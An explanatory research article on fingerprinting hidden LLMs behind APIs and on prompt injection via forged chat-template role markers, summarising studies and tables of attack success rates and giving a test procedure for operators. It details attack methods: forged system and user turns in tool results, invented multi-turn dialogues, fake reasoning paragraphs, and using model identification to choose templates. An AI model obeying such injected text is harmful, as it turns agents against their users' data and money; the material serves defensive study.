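Reflection 70B's developer released it in September 2024 and presented it as a further-trained version of Llama 3.1. The weights were public on Hugging Face, but the developer also offered the model through a private server. Users soon alleged that this server was passing their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

gileneo opened a thread titled *Report* on the model's Hugging Face page, calling the model's benchmark results "not real". A reply supporting the allegation cites tokenization, a META tag, a system message users had extracted, and questions that revealed Claude. It adds that the server filtered out and replaced the word "Claude". The thread includes no token counts or transcripts that would let a reader check these claims.

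The token counts could have been the strongest evidence. If the server's counts did not fit Llama 3.1's tokenizer, it was not running the model the developer had published. If they fit Claude's, that would point to Anthropic. Software often strips text that it treats as structure, and the argument from the META tag was presumably that the tag vanished from the server's replies as it did from Claude's. Many programs strip tags, though, so this evidence is weaker unless the two services also handled other tags the same way.

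Replacing the word "Claude" suggests that somebody wanted to hide something. A supporter of the allegation argued in the thread that a server that sent requests to the wrong model by accident would not also edit out that model's name. But the edit alone doesn't prove that Claude was answering, because models sometimes learn to call themselves Claude from their training data. Xi notes that copies of GLM models running on people's own machines have done so. A developer might remove the name to avoid that embarrassment.

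One participant disputed the whole allegation, saying that anyone could run the model and that the accusers were relying on a broken OpenRouter setup that nobody could reproduce. But the allegation was about a private server, and a file on Hugging Face can't show what that server was running. Another participant said that OpenRouter had only forwarded requests to the server. The complaint about reproduction is still partly valid. A participant assumed that the server later switched to GPT-4o, and if the model behind it was changing, later tests could not confirm earlier ones. Dated token counts for the same strings from the server, Llama 3.1 and Claude would have let others check the claim long afterwards.

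### What hosts can hide

The simplest way to hide a model's identity is to tell the model not to disclose it. CTGT found that Ox Alpha's system prompt told it not to reveal anything about its origins. This seems to work fairly well against direct questions. Xi cites about 300 attempts by users to get an anonymous model to identify itself, none of which produced a credible answer. The instruction doesn't affect the token count, because the serving software produces the count, not the model.

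Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Pony Alpha called itself GLM in response to certain prompts. That answer was correct, but a model's statement about its identity is poor evidence either way, since some copies of GLM call themselves Claude.

A host can block control-token probes by encoding typed markers as ordinary subwords. The model's own markers then take several tokens, just as foreign ones do. For Pony Alpha, this would have removed four of davedean's seventeen strings. Of the remaining thirteen, GLM-4 matches twelve, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 nine each, and Llama 3 eight. All four tokenizers agree on six of these. On the other seven, GLM-4 matches six, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 three each, and Llama 3 two, so GLM-4 is still the clear best match without any control tokens.

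Ordinary text has to go through the tokenizer whatever a filter does, so the filter can't change how many tokens fifteen digits take without changing the model's input. The types of probe that The Next Web lists for CTGT's Ox Alpha test were all ordinary text, and they were enough to match Ox Alpha to GLM-5.

Deleting typed markers can reveal more about the model than re-encoding them. If the filter deletes only the markers of the host's own model, those markers add nothing to the token count, while other families' markers still add several tokens each. The tester can then identify the model's family by which markers add nothing. Rejecting messages that contain markers also reveals the family if the host rejects only that family's markers.

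To block the counting method itself, a host has to interfere with the token counts, for example by omitting them, rounding them or calculating them with a different tokenizer. Customers who pay by the token need accurate counts, but the host of a free stealth model doesn't bill its users, so it can hide the counts with little downside. Even without accurate counts, users of many services can limit a reply to a chosen number of tokens and see how much of a known text those tokens cover.

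Hosts can easily overlook other details. Ox Alpha's developer hid its name from the listing and the model's answers, but kept the error message and temperature range from its own service. The code names may also have been hints. Pony Alpha appeared just before the Year of the Horse, and Z.ai said the name Ox came from a recent Chinese film. Some hosts stay hidden, or at least unconfirmed. In Xi's collection of twenty stealth releases from nine companies, one model had stayed anonymous for more than eight months.

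### Identifying a model from its answers

When token counts are missing or untrustworthy, a tester can compare the models' answers instead. This can also distinguish models that share a tokenizer, since models with different training tend to respond differently.

LLMmap (Pasquini et al., 2025) sends an application a small set of questions that experts chose because models answer them in distinctive ways. A classifier trained on the answers of known models then picks the most likely version. Pasquini and colleagues reported accuracy above 95 percent across 42 versions with as few as eight questions, but that figure applies to models the classifier was trained on. A stealth model is usually a new version, so the classifier can at best identify its nearest known relative.

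*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies a model from much less text. When asked to name a colour, pick a number or call a coin toss, a model gives some answers more often than others, and the proportions differ between models. The tester asks the same question many times and compares the proportions with a stored reference. The method does not need the long replies or access to internal probabilities that many earlier methods require.

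*GLM 5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a page by the company Tosea, offers a free checker built on Bruckner's data. In its reference figures for one question, the answer "57" appears once and makes up 3.6 percent of the total, which implies about 28 answers. In a sample that small, an answer the model gives half the time can easily come out nine percentage points too high or too low. One question is therefore not enough to separate similar models, and the checker uses several.

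Bruckner collected the reference answers at a temperature of 1.0 with a one-word system prompt. A host that adds a long hidden prompt or fixes a lower temperature may shift the proportions without changing the model. The checker would then report a difference even though the weights are the same. Token counting is more reliable here because subtraction removes the hidden prompt's tokens from the count.

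Xi objects more broadly that methods of this type assume the host isn't resisting. The developer of a stealth model can change how it speaks with a system prompt or some extra training. The objection is reasonable, but Xi doesn't measure how much this lowers the accuracy of LLMmap or Bruckner's method. Xi's own accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. In a check of ten stealth models whose developers were already known, the listed settings matched the official ones exactly in seven cases, differed only in precision in two, and matched partly in one. This shows that the listings are mostly consistent with the later releases, but not that an auditor starting without the answer would have found the right model in seven cases out of ten.

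Audits of model substitution check whether a service provides the model it advertises. This is easier than naming an unknown model, because the auditor needs only one reference. Xi cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of shadow APIs, third-party services that claim to give access to well-known models, in which 45.83 percent of LLMmap checks failed. Xi also gives this number as the share of services that failed, which is a different quantity, so it is best read as a sign that failures were common. LLMmap's error rate in its developers' tests was about 5 percent, which could not explain so many failures unless LLMmap does much worse on these services.

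A seller may fail the check because it substituted a cheaper model, but it may also be running a compressed copy of the right model or adding its own instructions, so a failure doesn't prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues also found large gaps in answer quality, which matter to a customer whatever the cause.

A seller could pass a single test and still cheat by sending only part of its traffic to a cheaper model. Xi describes two methods: IRIS, which looks for this kind of mixing, and Stability Monitor, which samples a service repeatedly and raises an alarm when its answers drift. The alarm shows that something changed but doesn't identify the old model or the new one. That may be enough for an auditor enforcing a contract to ask the seller for an explanation.

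The two approaches work best together. Token counts are easy to collect and vary little between runs, so they can quickly exclude most families. Answer-based tests can then compare the remaining family's versions, which have identical token counts.

### Legitimate and hostile uses

Buyers have good reason to check which model they are using. The rules on keeping and using their data depend on which company receives the text, and they can't assess a supplier without knowing who it is. Those who pay for a premium model also want to know whether the reseller provides it. Tosea's checker, built for this purpose, sends its questions from the user's own browser so that the user doesn't have to hand over their API key.

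Developers of stealth models have a reasonable interest in delaying identification. Z.ai used the anonymous period to test GLM-5.3-Flash, under the name Ox Alpha, on real work before anyone judged it by its maker's name. The model was identified within days, which cut the trial short but hardly hurt Z.ai, since the guessing also brought it a week of free publicity.

Attackers can use the same measurements. Once they know that an application runs a model from an open-weight family, they can download one from that family and test attacks on their own machine, where nobody logs failed attempts or blocks their account. They can also look up the family's control tokens in its published files to learn which markers the model may mistake for the start of a system message.

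## How forged role markers override a system prompt

Training teaches a chat model to prioritize its system prompt over other text, but developers rely on special markers to mark the system prompt. Someone who can imitate those markers can claim the same priority for their own text, even though the developer never granted it.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users or third parties. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool output.

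The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks for answers in Spanish, the model should comply, because the two instructions don't conflict. But it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to ignore all instructions in tool output, even those that didn't conflict.

Their training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, contained many such conflicts. Training on it made the model 63 percent better at resisting attempts to extract the system prompt. Writing the ranking into the system prompt without the training worked far less well, so models seem to learn the ranking mainly from examples. Later work has kept the ranking and added levels to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss format puts a developer role between system and user, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction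 Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels based on production systems.

The ranking works only if the model can identify who wrote each piece of text, and control tokens can't verify an author. If a tool result contains text that imitates the end of the tool's message and the start of a user's message, the model's training inclines it to give the words that follow a user's rank, because they appear where a user's words normally do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, calls this structural spoofing. The forgery tends to work best when the server converts typed markers into reserved ids, but ordinary text that resembles the markers sometimes works too.

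### Who forges the markers and who is harmed

A user can put forged role markers in their own message, usually to get around the developer's restrictions or read the developer's confidential instructions. The user's text already has user-level authority, so only imitating a system message would raise it.

Forged markers can also arrive in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker is then a third party, and the victim is normally the user. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the sender. This attacker starts from the lowest rank but can succeed by imitating the user, without reaching the highest rank, because users are entitled to have their own emails forwarded.

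Some applications put text from strangers in the user message. For example, a program that sorts customer reviews may put its instructions in the system message and each review in the user message. Wallace and colleagues recommend this layout for such tasks.

### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested forged role markers in tool results. Their attacker can change what a tool returns but can't see the user's request or the developer's prompt. They wrote each malicious instruction in plain text, with an opening line that demanded attention. They then put the same words in the target model's own chat template, marking the opening line as system text and the instruction as a user's message.

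The attacks were tested on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent gives the agent a simulated tool result and checks whether the agent then calls the attacker's tool, either to cause direct harm or to steal data. AgentDojo has the agent work through complete tasks, and the tests used those involving Slack, travel booking and banking. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out every step of the injected task.

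Chang and colleagues tested nine models, six of them with public templates. Across those six, forged markers raised the average attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo, and from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent.

In a multi-turn variant, the tool result contains an invented conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the attacker's task is necessary. GPT-4.1 wrote these seven-turn conversations, and the researchers checked them by hand. The AgentDojo success rates, in percent, were as follows.

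| Model | Instruction in plain text | Instruction with forged markers | Dialogue in plain text | Dialogue with forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Average | 5.2 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 39.0 |

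Much of the effect here came from the dialogue alone. On Qwen3, a plain-text dialogue worked better than a single instruction with forged markers. On InjecAgent, however, the dialogue lowered the average plain-text success rate from about 15 to 8 percent, but reached 52.33 percent with forged markers. Even with markers, the dialogue did worse than the single forged instruction against Llama 4 and Kimi K2 on AgentDojo.

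Chang and colleagues think the attack works better on models whose templates mark roles clearly. Grok-2's template has little more than a light separator, and forged markers raised the attack's success rate on InjecAgent only from 16.5 to 17.7 percent. But the same markers tripled the rate for Grok-2 on AgentDojo, so how clearly a template marks roles can't be the whole explanation.

The attack also disrupted the users' own tasks. Qwen3 completed 80.7 percent of them with no attack, 50.9 percent with a plain-text injection and 28.3 percent with one that used forged role markers. The researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. They compared only the weights on the user's and the attacker's instructions. Adding markers raised the attacker's share from 47 to 54 percent on Qwen3 and from 49 to 68 percent on gpt-oss. This fits the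 idea that markers make the injected text more influential, though attention weights alone don't establish why a model acts as it does.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

These attacks copied the target's own template, which requires knowing the model or at least its family. Chang and colleagues also attacked each model with other models' templates to see how much this matters.

On InjecAgent, using another model's template beat plain text in only 12 of 35 pairings of open models, and in seven of those by less than half a percentage point. Against Llama 4, plain text succeeded 50.1 percent of the time, while other models' templates succeeded between 14.0 and 40.5 percent of the time. On AgentDojo, another model's template beat plain text in 25 of 34 pairings, but always did worse than the target model's own. Against gpt-oss, for example, its own template succeeded 51.4 percent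 of the time, Qwen3's succeeded 10.8 percent of the time, and GLM-4.5's never succeeded.

A forged template is more likely to work on a different model if the two models' templates are similar. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 end a turn with the same marker, and each is vulnerable to the other's template. On InjecAgent, Qwen3's template succeeded against Kimi K2 in 53.7 percent of cases, compared with 67.3 percent for Kimi K2's own. An attacker who has used token counts to identify the model's family may therefore be able to forge a working template without knowing the exact version.

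Closed models have secret templates, so Chang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with templates from open models. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4 to 40.1 percent, and the Grok-2 template raised the rate against Grok-3 from 8.2 to 37.0 percent. The researchers infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of related open models.

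Other results fit this explanation less well. On InjecAgent, Grok-3 was far more vulnerable to the template of Google's Gemma 3 than to Grok-2's (50.9 percent against 19.7 percent). On AgentDojo, five of the seven templates were less effective than plain text against Gemini. Another possibility is that closed models learned to recognise popular formats from examples in their training data.

Keeping the model's identity secret gives only limited protection. When Chang and colleagues combined templates from several model families in one tool result, the attack worked better than plain text on all three models they tried. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), Deng, Wu and colleagues automated the search for effective templates and reached an average success rate of 79.76 percent on AgentDojo against seven closed-source agents.

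### Tests in the user's message

Most measurements of forged markers concern tool results in agents, and few directly test user text against a system prompt. The idea isn't new, though. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes adding an invented exchange to a user's query. Six months later, *Separator Injection Attack* (2025) still found that researchers had largely overlooked how role markers affect a model's behaviour.

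*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) reports the most direct test. The system message set a simple task, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The user message contained the text, followed by an instruction to print a fixed code instead. The attack counted as a success if the code appeared in the reply.

The researchers gave this instruction in plain text, in a forged user turn and in a forged system turn. They then repeated the plain-text and forged-user tests with a warning in the system message that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The table gives the success rates in percent over 296 texts.

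| Model | Plain text | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Plain text, with warning | Forged user turn, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1 | 99.7 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 100.0 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 98.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 |

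The results for Llama 3.1 and Ministral are the best direct evidence that forged markers can defeat a system prompt. On these two models, the warning stopped nearly every plain-text injection but almost none of the forged user turns. Gemma 4 mostly resisted both attacks, gpt-oss-20b followed the injected instructions in both, and on Qwen3.8 the forged turn was less effective than the plain-text injection.

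The forged user turn has the same rank as the user's real message. It imitates a finished answer followed by a new request, so it probably works by making the developer's task look complete. In an ordinary chat, a user could send a real second message instead, and the tests don't compare the two. The result therefore matters most for programs that put strangers' documents in the user turn.

The forged system turn is closer to what a user would need to outrank the developer, and its results are mixed. It did worse than plain text on three of the five models and raised the success rate by about ten points on Qwen3.8. On gpt-oss-20b, plain text already worked almost every time. But on a sixth model, which other researchers had trained for a study of instructions and data, the forged system turn succeeded 98.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for plain text.

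One possible reason for the weak results is that a system message normally comes at the start. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state which role it assigns to each token. The probes rated text as less likely to be system text the later it appeared, and inserting system markers made no difference. The layout of the forged turns may also matter, since Yang and colleagues changed more than the role name.

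### How far plain text gets without markers

Ye and colleagues argue that models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. They trained their probes on identical web text inside different genuine markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put user messages from real conversations inside tool markers. On four models, the probes still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text.

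Researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions claimed that the user had written it. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command registered least as user text to 70 percent where it registered most.

Forged markers often add a lot to the effect of an attack's wording. Zhan and colleagues compared them with role labels in plain words, again in tool results. On InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, forged markers raised the success rate from 0.0 to 71.5 percent on GLM-4.5, from 20.4 to 84.8 percent on Qwen3-8B, and from 51.6 to 98.2 percent on Llama 3.1.

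Both findings make sense if models combine several clues about who is speaking, including markers, wording, position and explicit claims. An imitation marker can be one of these clues even when the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), models often mistake such imitations in tool results for a real user's message, especially when the request sounds like one a user would make.

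How much the markers help also depends on the instruction. Yang and colleagues repeated their test without the warning, using a second instruction with different wording. The average plain-text rate rose from 62 to 85 percent, and the forged user turn's lead over plain text shrank from about 37 points to 6. On Ministral the lead disappeared, with both versions at 66.2 percent.

Forged markers therefore raise an injection's success rate most when a model has learned to resist plain-text instructions but not forged role boundaries. In Chang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, gpt-oss-120b almost never obeyed plain-text injections but obeyed about half of the forged ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smaller gpt-oss-20b obeyed nearly every plain-text injection, so there was almost no room for markers to raise the rate. The tests also made different requests, and a model has much less reason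 to refuse to print a harmless code than to send someone's money to a stranger. A published success rate is a poor guide to another product unless the test used a similar model, put the injected text in the same place and asked for a similar action.

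## How to measure the authority a model gives to control tokens

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can measure how much forged markers would help an attacker. The operator controls the tokenizer, so they can give the model the same injected text twice, encoding the markers once as reserved ids and once as subwords, and compare how often the attack succeeds. The characters are identical, so only the encoding can explain a difference. ChatInject changed the text and the ids together, so it couldn't separate their effects. An operator can do so by repeating Zhan and colleagues' procedure, which separated them, on another model.

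### Preparing the prompts

The test needs a few hundred cases, each with a user's request, some tools and a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. Zhan and colleagues took 400 cases from each of InjecAgent's two attack types, direct harm and data stealing. They put a forged block in every tool result that ends the tool's turn, opens a system turn containing the instruction, and reopens the user's turn. An attack succeeded if the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

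They prepared each case in four versions.

| Version | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids | Normal tokens |
| Matched | Reserved ids | First few words broken into extra tokens |
| Split | Subword tokens | Normal tokens |
| Plain words | None, only labels such as "System:" | Normal tokens |

The reserved, matched and split versions look the same on screen, so the operator has to send token ids to the model instead of text. If the split version goes to the server as text, the tokenizer will turn its markers back into reserved ids.

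Before running each case, Zhan and colleagues confirmed that the three versions decoded to the same text, that the split tool result contained no reserved id, and that the matched and split versions had the same number of tokens. Without these checks, an operator could compare two copies of the same prompt and conclude that reserved ids make no difference.

### Calculating the identity gap

Splitting the markers removes their reserved ids, but it also lengthens the prompt, by 7 or 8 tokens on GLM-4.5 and 31 to 33 on Llama 3.1. Earlier research found that dividing the same text into unusual tokens can change how a model behaves, even when no control tokens are involved. Comparing only the reserved and split versions would therefore mix the effect of removing the reserved ids with the effect of changing the tokenization.

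The matched version solves this by keeping the reserved ids and adding the same number of tokens elsewhere. The identity gap is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between the matched and split versions:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{matched}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{split}}.$$

Both versions use the same $n$ cases. If $b$ is the number of cases in which only the matched version succeeds, and $c$ the number in which only the split version does, then

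$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

For the direct-harm cases on Llama-3.1-8B, the reserved version succeeded 98.2 percent of the time and the matched version 97.8 percent, so the extra tokens barely reduced the attack's success. The split version succeeded 39.7 percent of the time, about 58 points lower, or roughly 233 of the 400 cases. Plain words succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, so on this model a forged template without its reserved ids worked less often than no template at all.

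If the control is biased, it probably understates the gap slightly. It breaks ordinary words into pieces that the tokenizer would not normally produce, whereas the split markers use its standard subwords. If the unusual pieces make the text harder for the model to process, they weaken the matched attack and shrink the measured gap.

Each test needs more than one run because results can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. The variation arises because the way the server groups requests changes how it rounds numbers. Between 0.8 and 23.7 percent of individual outcomes changed between identical runs, depending on the model and attack type, though overall success rates moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran each test three to five times. They applied the exact McNemar test, which checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ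 by more than chance would explain, and accepted a gap only if it was significant in every run.

The limit on reply length can also distort the result, because a reply that stops before the tool call looks like a failed attack. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the server cut off 11.8 percent of Seed-OSS-36B's replies to the reserved version, and the gap was 54.4 points. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the gap was 58.6 points.

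### Results for four model families

The table gives the success rates in percent and the gap in percentage points, with 400 cases in each row.

| Model | Attack | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
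| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

Every gap except Qwen3-8B's on data stealing was significant in every run. On Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, most of the forged template's effect came from the reserved ids. On Qwen3-8B, most of it came from the text of the markers. The split template's success rate on that model was 55 points higher than that of plain words on direct harm, and capitalizing only the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points. On the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, the same edit changed the success rate by less than 10 points.

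Zhan and colleagues also tested whether disruption right next to the markers could explain the result. They moved the extra tokens to the ordinary text just before or just after a marker and left the reserved ids intact. On Llama 3.1, extra tokens just after the marker lowered the attacker's score on direct harm by 14.5 points, but a gap of 44 points remained. Running Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS in a second program gave almost the same gaps.

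The wording of the forged block affects the gap more on some models than on others. One alternative block reported that the tool had worked, then gave the instruction in a forged user turn. Qwen3-8B obeyed it about 94 percent of the time in all three encodings, leaving no gap. Another block gave a gap of 18.8 points on the same model. Llama 3.1's gap stayed between 55 and 62 points across the three blocks. An operator should therefore try several blocks, because a gap of zero with one of them may only mean that the attack works equally well in every encoding.

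Small gaps also take more cases to detect. On direct harm with Qwen3-8B, only one of three samples of 400 cases gave a significant gap in every run. With all 510 cases, the gap was 7.1 points and significant in every run.

### Smaller gaps in complete tasks

The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete the attacker's task. Across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, they were 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. The next table gives the attack success rate in percent for a separate set of 224 pairs, first with the matched version and then with the split one.

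| Model | Banking | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 → 18.4 | 42.0 → 33.3 | 30.2 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.7 → 13.5 | 26.7 → 6.7 | 17.3 → 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 22.1 → 7.5 | 18.0 → 2.7 | 3.9 → 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1 → 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

The attacks succeeded less often with split markers in all ten combinations, and in six of them the gap was significant in every run. Some gaps were smaller partly because the attacks succeeded less often to begin with. On Llama 3.1's banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the success rate by 12.4 points, which was 65 percent of the attacks that had worked. On InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, it cut the rate by 58 points, which was about 60 percent of the attacks that had worked. An operator comparing benchmarks should look at both the difference and the proportion.

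### The vector behind the marker

To test whether the marker's vector alone accounts for the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved version's tokens and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. They did this on two models with all 510 direct-harm cases. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Input at the marker positions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The markers' own vectors | 98.2 | 84.1 |
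| Another control token's vector | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| The vector of the nearest ordinary token | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| The average of the marker's subword vectors | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Markers split into subwords | 39.8 | 78.2 |

The result is clearer on Llama 3.1. The average of the subword vectors recovered only about a third of the lost success, although it took up as many positions as the real marker. The vector of another control token, the one that introduces a tool call, recovered nearly all of it. On Qwen3-8B, the gap was only 4.5 points in this experiment, so there was little for any replacement to restore or remove.

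The researchers also tried splitting the markers differently. Qwen3's turn-opening marker can be split into ordinary tokens in 90 ways, and they chose the split whose average vector was closest to the marker's own. Restoring the reserved id still added 18 to 47 points on the three models they tried.

Their explanation is that reserved markers appear in training only at real turn boundaries, so the model learns to treat the marker's vector as a sign that a new turn with instructions has begun. A forged marker with the same vector then has the same effect.

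The swaps suggest that this signal is quite general. Llama 3.1's tool-call token doesn't normally open a system turn, but its vector worked almost as well when it replaced every marker in the forged block. Perhaps the model responds to something that control tokens' vectors share and relies on the ordinary word "system" to identify the speaker, though the swaps don't test this directly. The nearest ordinary token also worked on Llama 3.1, so the signal doesn't require a reserved id. An attacker who searches for such tokens can therefore recover much of what re-encoding removes.

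### The effect of instruction tuning

If the signal comes from training on conversations, base models shouldn't have it. Base models are hard to test in the usual way because they don't end their turns, so Zhan and colleagues measured logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. They supplied each model's output up to the point where it had to name a tool, then subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool. The identity gap in logits is this difference in the matched version minus the difference in the split version.

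| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

Each additional logit in a gap multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by about 2.7. All three gaps rose with instruction tuning, and none of the base models clearly preferred the reserved markers. The effect of the extra tokens did not change significantly, so instruction tuning probably did not just make the models more sensitive to longer prompts.

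The sizes are harder to interpret. Seed-OSS has the smallest logit gap after tuning but one of the largest gaps in actual attacks, so this measure can show the direction of the change but not predict how many attacks will succeed. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the tuning caused the change.

### Why reasoning matters on Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the identity gap on direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with reserved ids succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate of the split version fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent. Most of this fall came from replies that called no tool, whose share rose from 25 to 64 percent in a run that tested both settings together.

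The likely explanation is that Qwen3-8B can detect a forged turn in two ways. With the reserved ids, it responds almost immediately. Without them, it has to infer from the text that a new turn seems to have started, and reasoning helped the attacker here by giving the model a chance to do so.

The same pattern appeared on Qwen3-32B, where the gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points, because the split version already succeeded in few of the direct-harm cases and its success rate could not fall much further.

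Encoding typed markers as subwords gives Qwen3-8B little protection with reasoning on but blocks more than half of these attacks with reasoning off. An operator should therefore run the test with the same reasoning setting as the live service, and repeat it if the setting changes.

### The study that found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already split each marker into single characters on Qwen3-8B and measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call. Splitting the markers lowered it from 100.00 to 99.99 percent, while removing their brackets lowered it to 0.05 percent. They concluded that the reserved ids hardly matter and that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag.

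Zhan and colleagues repeated this measurement as closely as they could. Like the earlier team, they kept only cases in which the reserved attack worked and plain words failed. They then forced the model to begin a tool call and calculated the probability that it would choose the attacker's tool from those available. That probability fell from 99.998 to 99.860 percent on Qwen3-8B, nearly the same result as before, and from 95.5 to 55.7 percent on Llama 3.1.

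On Qwen3-8B, the probability under the reserved version was above 99 percent in every selected case, so the measure had almost no room to register an effect. When the researchers let the model write its own reply, splitting the markers into characters reduced the attack success rate by 54 points.

Forcing the model to begin a tool call probably accounts for much of the difference between this large drop and the probability that stays near 100 percent. In a real reply, the model can reason about the instruction, answer the user or call no tool. The forced measure excludes these outcomes and records only which tool the model would name.

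The reconstruction may not be exact, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure only briefly and used attack templates produced by an automated search. Still, both teams found that the text of the markers matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. The mistake was to generalise from a model on which the text is unusually important, using a measure that could hardly go down. Operators should check that their own measure has room to change, and count completed tool calls as well as probabilities.

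### Roles inferred from style

Ye and colleagues support their style account partly with probes on a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning when the conversation had the correct markers. The average was 83 percent without any markers and 85 percent with the whole conversation inside a user turn.

They also tested this with an attack that added a paragraph to harmful requests. The paragraph was written to look like the model's private reasoning and ended with the conclusion that the request was allowed. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 4 percent for the requests alone and for standard attacks. When another model rewrote each paragraph in more ordinary language but kept its argument, the success rate fell to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b,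 the rewriting also lowered the probes' estimate that the text was reasoning from 79 to 29 percent.

Rewriting a paragraph may make it less persuasive, whichever role the model assigns it. The researchers partly addressed this by using absurd arguments, such as claiming that the user was wearing a green shirt. These worked about as well as plausible ones (60 versus 63 percent), so the quality of the argument seems to matter little. But style could still affect a model in ways unrelated to roles, and the probes alone can't rule this out.

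The style account best explains the Qwen3-8B results with reasoning on, where an attack worked better the more its text looked like a real template. Success rose from 20.4 percent with plain words to 39.6 percent with altered marker names and 74.7 percent with the real markers as subwords. The account also explains why forged reasoning can work without forged markers.

It does not explain Llama 3.1, where the order was reversed. Success fell from 52.0 percent with plain words to 46.1 percent with altered names and 40.2 percent with the real names as subwords. It also does not explain how attacks with exactly the same text could differ by 39 to 66 points on three model families. Ye and colleagues changed the text around the command in each of their agent attacks, so they could not have isolated the effect of the ids.

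One of their own findings supports the importance of token ids. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it, and the tokenizer gives it a different id from "The" in the middle of a sentence. The version without a space strongly raised the probes' estimate that the text was reasoning, but the version with a space did not.

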